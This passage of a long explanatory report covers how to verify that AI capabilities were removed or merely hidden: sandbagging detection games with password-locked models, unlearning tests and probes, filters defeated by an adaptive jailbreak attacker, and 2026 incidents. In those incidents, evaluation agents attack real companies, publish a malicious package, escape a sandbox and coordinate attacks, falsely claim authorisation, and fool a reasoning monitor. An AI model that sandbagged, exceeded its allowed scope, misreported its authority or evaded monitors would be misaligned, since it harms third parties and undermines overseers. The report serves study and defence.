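In the first phase the blue team relied mostly on *black-box* methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. These methods failed on Cedar because its wrong answers resembled a small model's genuine mistakes. One question listed some furniture and instruments, including five trombones, and asked for the number of instruments. With the password, Cedar listed them and correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar made a similar list but counted the trombones once and answered 8, and nothing in this answer suggests that it could have done better. The real 8-billion-weight model also made a list, and answered 6.

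An earlier practice round had been easier. One of its sandbaggers had learned from a model told to do badly, and sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

The blue team also tried many prompts, expecting a sandbagger's score to rise sharply. Honest models often improved just as much, even with prompts unrelated to the task. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. Automated tools for reading the models' answers were no better at identifying sandbaggers, and one flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a sign of deliberate calibration.

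Yew is the most relevant model for judging a downgrade. It was a copy of the 8-billion-weight model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked large but performed like a small model. The blue team knew how well the small model did, but expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and mistook its genuine failures for sandbagging. An inspector could make the same mistake about a model whose developer has really removed an ability.

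The blue team had one method that looked inside the models. A *probe* is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that estimates something from a model's internal numbers. The team fitted probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and the probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also produced high readings, and the team did not trust the method enough to rely on it. Later research gives some support to that caution. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes work differently from model to model and transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another.

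### Training on one correct example

When the rules allowed training, the blue team took one record of a stronger model solving a task correctly and fine-tuned the suspect model on it many times. The team then tested the model at several stages of training and kept the best score. Training on a single example restored Cedar's full performance and even raised it above the level that the password unlocked.

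The team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered its estimate from 93% to 49%. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved hacking puzzle, and its score rose about 35 percentage points. Cedar, by contrast, improved at hacking by 17 points after training on a science question. A tester who suspects a hidden ability therefore has to train on that ability, because training on other tasks may not improve it. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help with either sandbagger.

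Training also improved honest models such as Baobab, which gained 10 points on the science questions after training on one of them. The blue team still suspected it. Nearly every model learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by repeating the example. In that game, training taught the models something new instead of revealing a hidden ability.

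The size of an improvement can also be a misleading measure of sandbagging. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so much of the gain from training was unrelated to sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers train a model on examples of the task before measuring its abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

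Training a downgraded machine on examples only partly shows whether an ability is missing or hidden. A large jump in its score after one example suggests that the ability was still there, unless the example contained the solution. If the score stays low after one example, 1,000 examples might still raise it.

These results come from one blue team and ten models, five of them from the practice round. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model. Password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. Such a model could do well in training to avoid further changes, then sandbag again later. In reinforcement learning, it could fail every attempt so that there are no successes to reward.

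The game's rules barred the red team from including an honest model that had lost more than five points on any of the tasks. Taylor and colleagues explain that they had no reliable way to confirm that a model had really lost an ability, so they could not rule out that a weakened model was sandbagging.

### The retrained model as a standard

Researchers who study unlearning judge whether an ability is really missing by comparing the altered model with a *retrained reference*, a model trained in the same way but without the material to be unlearned. After a good removal, the two models should be indistinguishable.

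Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only for this goal. Training is partly random, so they compare the range of models it could produce. With *F* for the forget set, the standard is

distance(altered models, models retrained without *F*) ≤ τ

where τ is the largest difference that counts as acceptable. A lower test score is not always closer to this standard. A retrained model can guess some answers or work them out from what it knows, so a model that fails every question may be further from it.

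Yoon and colleagues also warn that a model can keep a skill after unlearning the examples it learned the skill from. For example, a model that has unlearned a set of worked mathematics problems may fail on those problems but still solve many others using what it learned from them. By the same reasoning, a model that no longer describes the break-ins in its training data might still be able to break into a new system.

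Developers of large models rarely have a retrained reference. They would have to pay for the whole training again, and if they could afford that, they could use the retrained model instead of unlearning. Dangerous abilities also lack a clear forget set. Yoon and colleagues point out that WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge used in many unlearning experiments, does not correspond to a defined part of anyone's training data. Hacking skill comes partly from ordinary programming manuals, so somebody has to decide which manuals to leave out when training the reference.

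Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied models trained in several stages, as most language models are. They conclude that even when the forget set is exact, an unlearning method cannot in general match retraining if it uses only that set and ignores the order in which the model learned things. Using the retained data as well could help, but the amount needed grows as that data becomes more varied.

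For some simpler kinds of model, mathematicians can prove that an altered model is close to a retrained one. These guarantees typically include a number ε, which means that, apart from a small allowance, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one model as with the other. An ε of 0.1, for example, limits the ratio to about 1.11. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes an attack that calculates a lower bound on the true ε. If that bound is higher than the stated ε, the guarantee is false, but a low bound may only mean that the attack was weak. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, note that existing proofs do not apply to language models trained in the usual way.

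*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even a real retraining would not convince an outsider by itself. The developer would also need evidence of what went into the training, such as the records and hashes proposed for inspecting chips.

### Testing the test

Small experiments can include a retrained reference, and some have exposed faults in the tests. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, examined a common test of whether deleted documents are still more familiar to a model than others. The test measures how well the model predicts each document, compared with the model before fine-tuning, and gives the chance that a randomly chosen deleted document ranks above a randomly chosen comparison document. A result near 0.5 means the test cannot tell the two groups apart, and researchers usually take this as proof of forgetting.

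Gulati and Wunder retrained models without the documents and applied the test to them, having decided in advance to accept scores between 0.45 and 0.55. On a collection of books, one retrained model scored 0.257, so the test rejected a model that met the standard exactly. The likely cause was the choice of comparison books. Before fine-tuning, the original model had probably read the deleted books but not the comparison books. With comparison books from the same group as the deleted ones, the score became 0.523.

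The test worked on a collection of scientific papers with one of the two models. On that collection and model, Gulati and Wunder tried three unlearning methods in various settings, and none passed all their checks, which also covered damage to the rest of the model. They used models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and looked only at material added during fine-tuning, so their thresholds may not suit larger models.

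A test can also be too weak to reject anything. Yang and Yeung compare a model's error on *m* supposedly forgotten facts with its error on *n* facts that it never learned. If the model still knows the forgotten facts, it should make smaller errors on them. The clearest possible result is that all *m* forgotten facts have smaller errors than all *n* others, and the chance of this happening by luck is one in

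(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!)

With four facts of each kind, that chance is one in 70. Yang and Yeung were judging up to 20 models at once and wanted at most a 5% chance of falsely rejecting any of them, so they needed a chance of one in 400 or lower for each model. Their test therefore could not have rejected any model, however much the model remembered. With 16 unlearned facts instead of four, the chance fell to one in 4,845, and the test rejected 498 of 820 models.

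### How altered models differ from retrained ones

Yong, Ong and Chan studied programs that sort images into classes, which take little enough computation to retrain many times. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), they made such a program forget one class and compared it with ten programs retrained without that class. They measured how similarly two programs represent the same images internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. The retrained programs had an average similarity to one another of about 0.80, so they give a normal range for the comparison.

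They then retrained programs on five images of the forgotten class and counted how many passes through those images the programs needed to recognise the class at least 90% of the time.

| Program | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Similarity to retrained programs | Runs that relearned the class | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
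| Unlearned with POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | Not reached |

Every program in the table appeared to have forgotten the class when judged only by its answers. But all four unlearning methods left internal representations outside the normal range, and programs from three of the methods could relearn the class faster than a retrained program could. The SCRUB result is less clear, because relearning destroyed the program's ability to recognise the other classes.

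A program's internal similarity to retrained ones did not predict relearning well. The Amnesiac program was the least similar, yet it did not relearn the class within the limit. POUR-D's program was slightly more similar than SSD's and relearned faster. An inspector who finds an abnormal representation can tell that the program differs from a retrained one, but not that the ability would return easily.

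Yong and colleagues treat a program outside the normal range as different from a retrained one, but they do not treat a result inside that range as proof that the program has forgotten. Their measurements could miss a difference, and a language model has far more ways to store a skill than an image classifier has to store a class.

### Certifying removal in language models

Yang and Yeung ran a similar comparison on nine language models with up to 1.7 billion weights. They taught each model invented facts, some to be forgotten later and the rest to be kept. To build a reference, they repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten. Using different random starting points gave them 45 cases.

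A common test of unlearning checks whether the altered model answers like the reference model when questions are worded as they were in training. Yang and Yeung rephrased the questions and found that models that had done well on this test still retained the knowledge, giving the right answers roughly 17 times as much probability as they would have if they had never learned the facts.

They then tried to certify removal by setting fixed limits on remaining knowledge, damage to the other facts, and the model's behaviour after relearning. The reference met all the limits in only one of the 45 cases. Even the model that had learned every fact and forgotten none exceeded the limit on damage in 41 cases. Without the reference, a researcher might have blamed the unlearning methods for failing to meet limits that were too strict.

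Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed limits with limits based on the reference, allowing for variation between retrainings. With these limits, at least one model passed in 15 of the 45 cases. In total, 38 of the 820 altered models passed, and 29 of those belonged to the Qwen family, which had the widest limits because its retraining results varied most. With the narrowest limits applied to every family, only four models passed.

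They also tested whether deliberate suppression could pass. They left all the knowledge in the model and reduced the probability of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of the 45 cases, the model passed every test based on questioning it. A relearning test would detect the suppression, because the knowledge returns at once. Yang and Yeung had no relearning records for the models they were certifying, so they left that test out of the revised certificate. They describe the certificate as a test for models produced by ordinary methods and do not claim that it can stop someone determined to cheat.

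The certificate also requires facts that nobody could guess. In another set of facts, the style of the answers let a model partly infer them without ever having learned them. The test used completely unfamiliar facts as its baseline and rejected every altered model. Most dangerous knowledge can be partly guessed because it follows from ordinary science or programming.

### Reading knowledge from internal activity

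Retraining a model for comparison is expensive, and questioning a model can fail to reveal what it has learned. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to determine directly from a model's internal numbers whether it has learned an answer. He adapted a police method in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one.

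The method works on multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model questions that it answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
2. For each option, record the list of internal numbers *x* that the model computes as it finishes reading that option.
3. Subtract the average for the wrong options from the numbers for the right one, and average the result over all the questions. This gives a pattern *w* that marks an option the model recognises as correct.
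4. For a new question, compare each option's numbers with this pattern by multiplying them pair by pair and adding up, *r* = *x* · *w*. The option with the highest *r* is the one the model recognises.

Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers. The method still identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions the models could not answer and 25% for guessing among four options. When he strengthened the pattern on a wrong option, one model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random patterns. This suggests that the model uses the pattern when it answers.

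| Model or treatment | Right option identified |
|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag | 85% |
| Password-locked by other researchers | 93% |
| Circuit breaking | 90% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 39%, down from 85% |
| Questions the model never knew | About 30–35% |

Dingeto concludes that the method separates models that hide knowledge from models that have lost it. But he counts knowledge as lost when no prompt or password brings it back, even if a little fine-tuning would, which is a weaker standard than removal as defined at the start. RMU is the clearest example, since earlier relearning tests recovered much of the knowledge it had suppressed. RMU disturbs the same internal numbers that Dingeto reads, so a low reading after it is consistent with knowledge that is still in the weights but temporarily out of reach.

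A high reading is more informative because it shows that a model recognises an answer it does not give. For circuit breaking, this reveals knowledge that the model might otherwise seem to have lost.

The method also needs a set of possible answers, and a skill such as breaking into a computer has no short list of them. To catch concealment in use, it needs a copy of the model from before the change as well. With such a copy, the method ranked a hidden answer above an unknown one 72% of the time for Dingeto's own sandbagger, and 85% to 89% of the time for two made by others. When he trained a model to defeat the method, the reading fell to the level of unknown questions, although the model kept the ability. Dingeto works for a software company, and several of his results come from a single training run.

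*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes another check of internal activity, which compares a model's responses to material it was meant to forget with its responses to similar material it was meant to keep. The check relies on the inspector's software reading the submitted model faithfully. Like Dingeto's method, it requires far more access than a customer of a closed model has.

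### A sequence of checks

Each method misses something that another can catch. The evidence supports using them in roughly this order:

1. *Define the ability and the comparison.* The developer states which tasks the model should no longer be able to do, and what a model that never learned them would score. A small model trained on filtered data may have to stand in for a full retrained reference.
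2. *Test the tests.* The inspector applies them to a model that has the ability and to one that never had it. If they do not reject the first and accept the second, their verdict on the downgraded model means little.
3. *Ask in unfamiliar ways.* Rephrased questions, other languages and a better harness can bring out an ability that survived only the original wording. One success is enough to reject the claim of removal.
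4. *Train on a few correct examples of the task.* This is the best way known to undo sandbagging, provided that the examples do not contain the answers to the test. The inspector gives the comparison model the same training.
5. *Run a relearning test.* The inspector compares how quickly the ability returns in the downgraded model and in the comparison model. This would expose the suppression that passed Yang and Yeung's other tests.
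6. *Read the internals.* A strong sign of recognition is a reason to reject the claim or investigate further. A weak one adds little, especially after a method such as RMU.

Retraining may restore the ability, so the inspector runs these checks on copies of the model. The inspector also compares hashes to confirm that the operator is running the weights that passed.

Self-replication is easier to check in one respect, because a working copy on another computer is clear evidence of success. A model can also be trained on an example, but a full demonstration would amount to an installation guide. A model that then succeeded on the same computer might only be repeating the steps, as the honest models did at noughts and crosses, so the test would have to use a computer with different hardware and faults. There is also no suitable comparison model, since any model that can manage servers has learned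 most of what copying requires.

A model that passed all six checks would have resisted a known amount of effort to draw out the ability about as well as a model that never had it. By the rule of three, the number of attempts would set an upper limit on how often the model could still succeed under the same conditions. The inspector could not assume the same limit for a thief with more money, better training material or a new method of elicitation. A pass also would not show what the model can do with instructions from someone else, or rule out that the model had been trained to deceive these checks and had succeeded.

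## What happened with models released in reduced or restricted form

Anthropic has experimented with weakening a commercial model's hacking skill during training. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sold models that keep the skill but have filters to stop customers from using it. In 2026, models from both companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

### The reduction in Claude Opus 4.7

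In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its most powerful model, Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking skill. A week later it put a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, on general sale. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower its hacking skill more than its other skills. It didn't give the method or the size of the effect there, or claim that the reduction made the model safe. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with filters that block dangerous requests.

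Anthropic had reported trying to reduce the model's cyber capabilities, but had not reported whether it succeeded. Some press reports went further. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic "deliberately throttles" these capabilities, and ITPro wrote that the company appeared to have "actively toned down" the same capabilities.

The system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, gives some idea of the result by comparing several models on three tests with their filters off. In CyberGym, a model has to trigger each of 1,507 known flaws in open-source programs, working from a description of the flaw. In ExploitBench, it has to turn known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks, and can score up to 16 points. In the third test, it has 250 attempts to build a working attack on part of an old version of the Firefox browser.

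| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | Working Firefox attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 74% | Not available | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 3.46 | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 5.02 | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 9.55 | 70.8% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi's review of the Opus 4.7 system card. The other figures come from Anthropic.

Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, but its CyberGym score did not rise. A successful reduction would produce this pattern. The Firefox results fit a successful reduction less well. The two models differ by only one working attack (three against two), but Opus 4.7 got at least part of the way in 35.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6. thezvi gives 45.2% for Opus 4.7, which would make the increase larger.

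Even the direction of the change is uncertain on Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles. According to thezvi, both models scored 96%, but hugobowne's *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.6 a perfect score on 35 puzzles. The difference of four percentage points is between one and two puzzles.

The wide gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview doesn't measure the reduction either, because Mythos Preview was more capable in general. Opus 4.8 later improved, but the cyber section of its system card does not mention a reduction, so some of the gain could come from Anthropic no longer holding back a skill, or all of it could be ordinary progress. In another test, where a model has to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were about equal.

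To isolate the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a model trained in the same way but without the reduction. Let *H* be a model's hacking score and *G* its score on other work, on comparable scales. With 0 for the model without the reduction and 1 for the model Anthropic released, the differential effect is

(*H*₀ − *H*₁) − (*G*₀ − *G*₁)

The published scores include only *H*₁ and *G*₁, so outsiders cannot calculate it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether any lost skill was removed or merely suppressed, because the announcement reports no relearning test.

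Anthropic later removed the safety training from a version of Opus 4.7 so that it would help with any request, and used it as an automated attacker against the company's own filters. This shows that a model with a deliberately weakened skill can still be useful for offensive work if it has access to a stronger model. It doesn't show that the reduction had failed, because the attacker was used to direct other models.

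### Later and smaller models

A model may acquire a dangerous skill even if its developer doesn't train it for that skill. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, for cyber tasks, and attributes whatever hacking skill it has to general improvement. Developers would therefore have to repeat a reduction made in one model, and probably strengthen it, in each more capable successor.

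A smaller model can still have dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) treats it, like its much larger models, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. For the harder task of developing new biological weapons, it rates Haiku 5.5 above Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model released only four months earlier.

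The smaller model did succeed at sabotage less often in one test. Anthropic gave models an ordinary job with a harmful side task, such as planting a hidden way into a computer system, and had an automated monitor watch them. When the monitor could not read the models' written reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and the larger Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku often declined to try, which explains part of the difference, so the figures do not measure ability alone. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Haiku almost never succeeded.

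### One model, two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a limited set of partners for defensive work in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5, the version for the general public, adds classifiers, which are automated filters that check requests for dangerous content. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a filter goes instead to the latest Opus model, which is weaker, and the user receives a notice. The full abilities remain in Fable 5's weights, so anyone who stole them would have Mythos 5.

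Filters have a large measured effect on direct requests. With them on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%. Neither model scored any points in the Firefox test.

Results were very different when the attacker could adapt. The automated attacker, based on Opus 4.7, could run a target model for up to 400 turns, split a task into harmless-looking steps and go back whenever a filter blocked it. It completed most of its tasks with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 despite their filters, but 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider that 5% a sign of significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

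Outside testers also attacked the new filters, mostly on a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. One company, Trajectory Labs, found a way to make the model exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt its method to the version used at launch. Another, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours and failed to obtain ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. These results are encouraging, but a criminal may have much longer than five days, and Anthropic chose the example tasks.

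The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is restricted in the same way and refuses advanced cyber requests. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with the classifiers off, the model attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs.

### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models, including Opus 4.7, had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how this happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

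Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company instead, downloading users' email addresses, reading their data and deleting an account. It attacked the same company in three other runs.

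It would be unfair to call this a failure of the reduction, because Anthropic had not claimed that the reduction made the model safe, and the model's instructions in the exercise were to attack. The models were also running without their filters, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains was intentional because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

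The incident suggests a limit to what such a reduction can prevent. According to Anthropic, the models in all three cases used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit complex flaws. Opus 4.7 almost never completed an attack on Firefox, but it did not need that level of skill to enter a real company's systems. To prevent the break-in, a downgrade would have had to remove much simpler skills, which professional security testers also use.

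The model's judgement about permission mattered more than its hacking skill. Anthropic later replayed the record up to various points and asked Opus 4.7 about the situation. In 89% of its answers it identified the target as a real company, but in 75% it claimed to be authorised to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model significantly less likely to continue the attack. Because the model gave its answers afterwards, they may not reflect what caused its original behaviour.

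### More capable models in the same position

Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack. It found that a user of the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public library for Python programs, so it published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

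Anthropic first attributed the attacks largely to the models' false belief that everything they reached was part of the exercise, but withdrew that explanation in a later analysis. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the original run one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Adding evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to say it was real but did not significantly reduce its attacks. The model abandoned its original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

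Instructions were also an unreliable way to restrict a model. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%.

A third model, used only for research inside Anthropic and about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. Anthropic at first found this somewhat encouraging, but when it replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

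Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Lower ability probably does not explain all of this difference, since Anthropic rates Opus 5 about level with Mythos 5 at automated AI research. Anthropic reports some evidence that additional alignment training helped. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

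Anthropic also found that Fable 5's classifiers and the new live monitors would each have blocked all three incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Any safeguard that relies on a model's own account of what it is doing has this weakness.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The four incidents comprise seven runs by four models, and the exercises differed. Nobody ran the same exercise on a version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction, so there is no way to tell from the record whether the reduction made a break-in less likely.

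### Copies started by the developer

Anthropic began its search because of a larger incident at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

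The agents were part of an OpenAI evaluation, so they did not need to copy themselves to increase their number. A ban on self-replication would have done little to stop this attack. Limiting how many agents ran at once, or putting a reliable barrier between them, would have addressed the danger directly.

Copies can also cause more harm without communicating. All four runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for their fictional target, because the copies shared the same weights and faced the same exercise. The model found user accounts in the company's database with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to coordinate with other agents in any of the four incidents.

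### Self-replication in the companies' safety rules

Both companies once treated the ability to replicate as a warning sign by itself. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs of replicating on its own, defined as passing half of a set of test tasks. The October 2024 version replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. It also added a separate threshold for automating AI research.

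That emphasis continued in October 2026, when Anthropic set its higher threshold for autonomy at AI able to replace large teams of leading researchers in risky fields, or to make their work much faster. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5, its leading model, had not reached this threshold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered a model's ability to escape its developer's control under "model autonomy". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting levels that require particular safeguards. It set such levels only for risks that met several criteria, including being measurable and severe, and AI self-improvement was one of them.

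These changes are defensible. Copying itself takes a model only ordinary system administration, so a threshold based on that ability would now catch many useful models, including some that are not very dangerous. A company that keeps its weights out of a model's reach also has a barrier that does not depend on the model's skill.

A threshold based on research ability can miss models that are able to copy themselves. In the Fudan experiments, a model with 14 billion weights copied itself onto a prepared computer, though it was nowhere near able to do the work of a team of leading researchers. This weakness matters most for open-weight models.

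Anthropic still handles self-replicating software through its filters, listing computer worm development among the prohibited uses that its classifiers block by default. The classifiers restrict customers who ask for a worm, but not the company's own agents when they run without filters.

The critic thezvi observed that Anthropic had not added hacking to the main risks in its policy, even after Mythos Preview. In August 2026 the company did raise its estimate of the risk from models behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain.

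### Whether a model has copied itself outside a test

No AI developer is known to have confirmed that one of its models copied its own weights to an outside computer, except in an experiment designed to test this. Anthropic reported that Claude had not done so, or deliberately tried to escape, in the first three incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work. Software selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

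In most of these transcripts, the model probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to copy itself, so it would be a mistake to apply the rule of three and conclude that the chance of self-copying is below one in 160 million. The search also relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and an earlier search of 141,006 runs had missed the January incident.

Victims may not notice either. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach after the July discovery had not detected the break-ins, which dated back as far as April. A copy that did no visible damage could be even harder to find.

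Most of this record comes from the companies. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial period of eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR can check how Anthropic interpreted its records and look for cases Anthropic missed.
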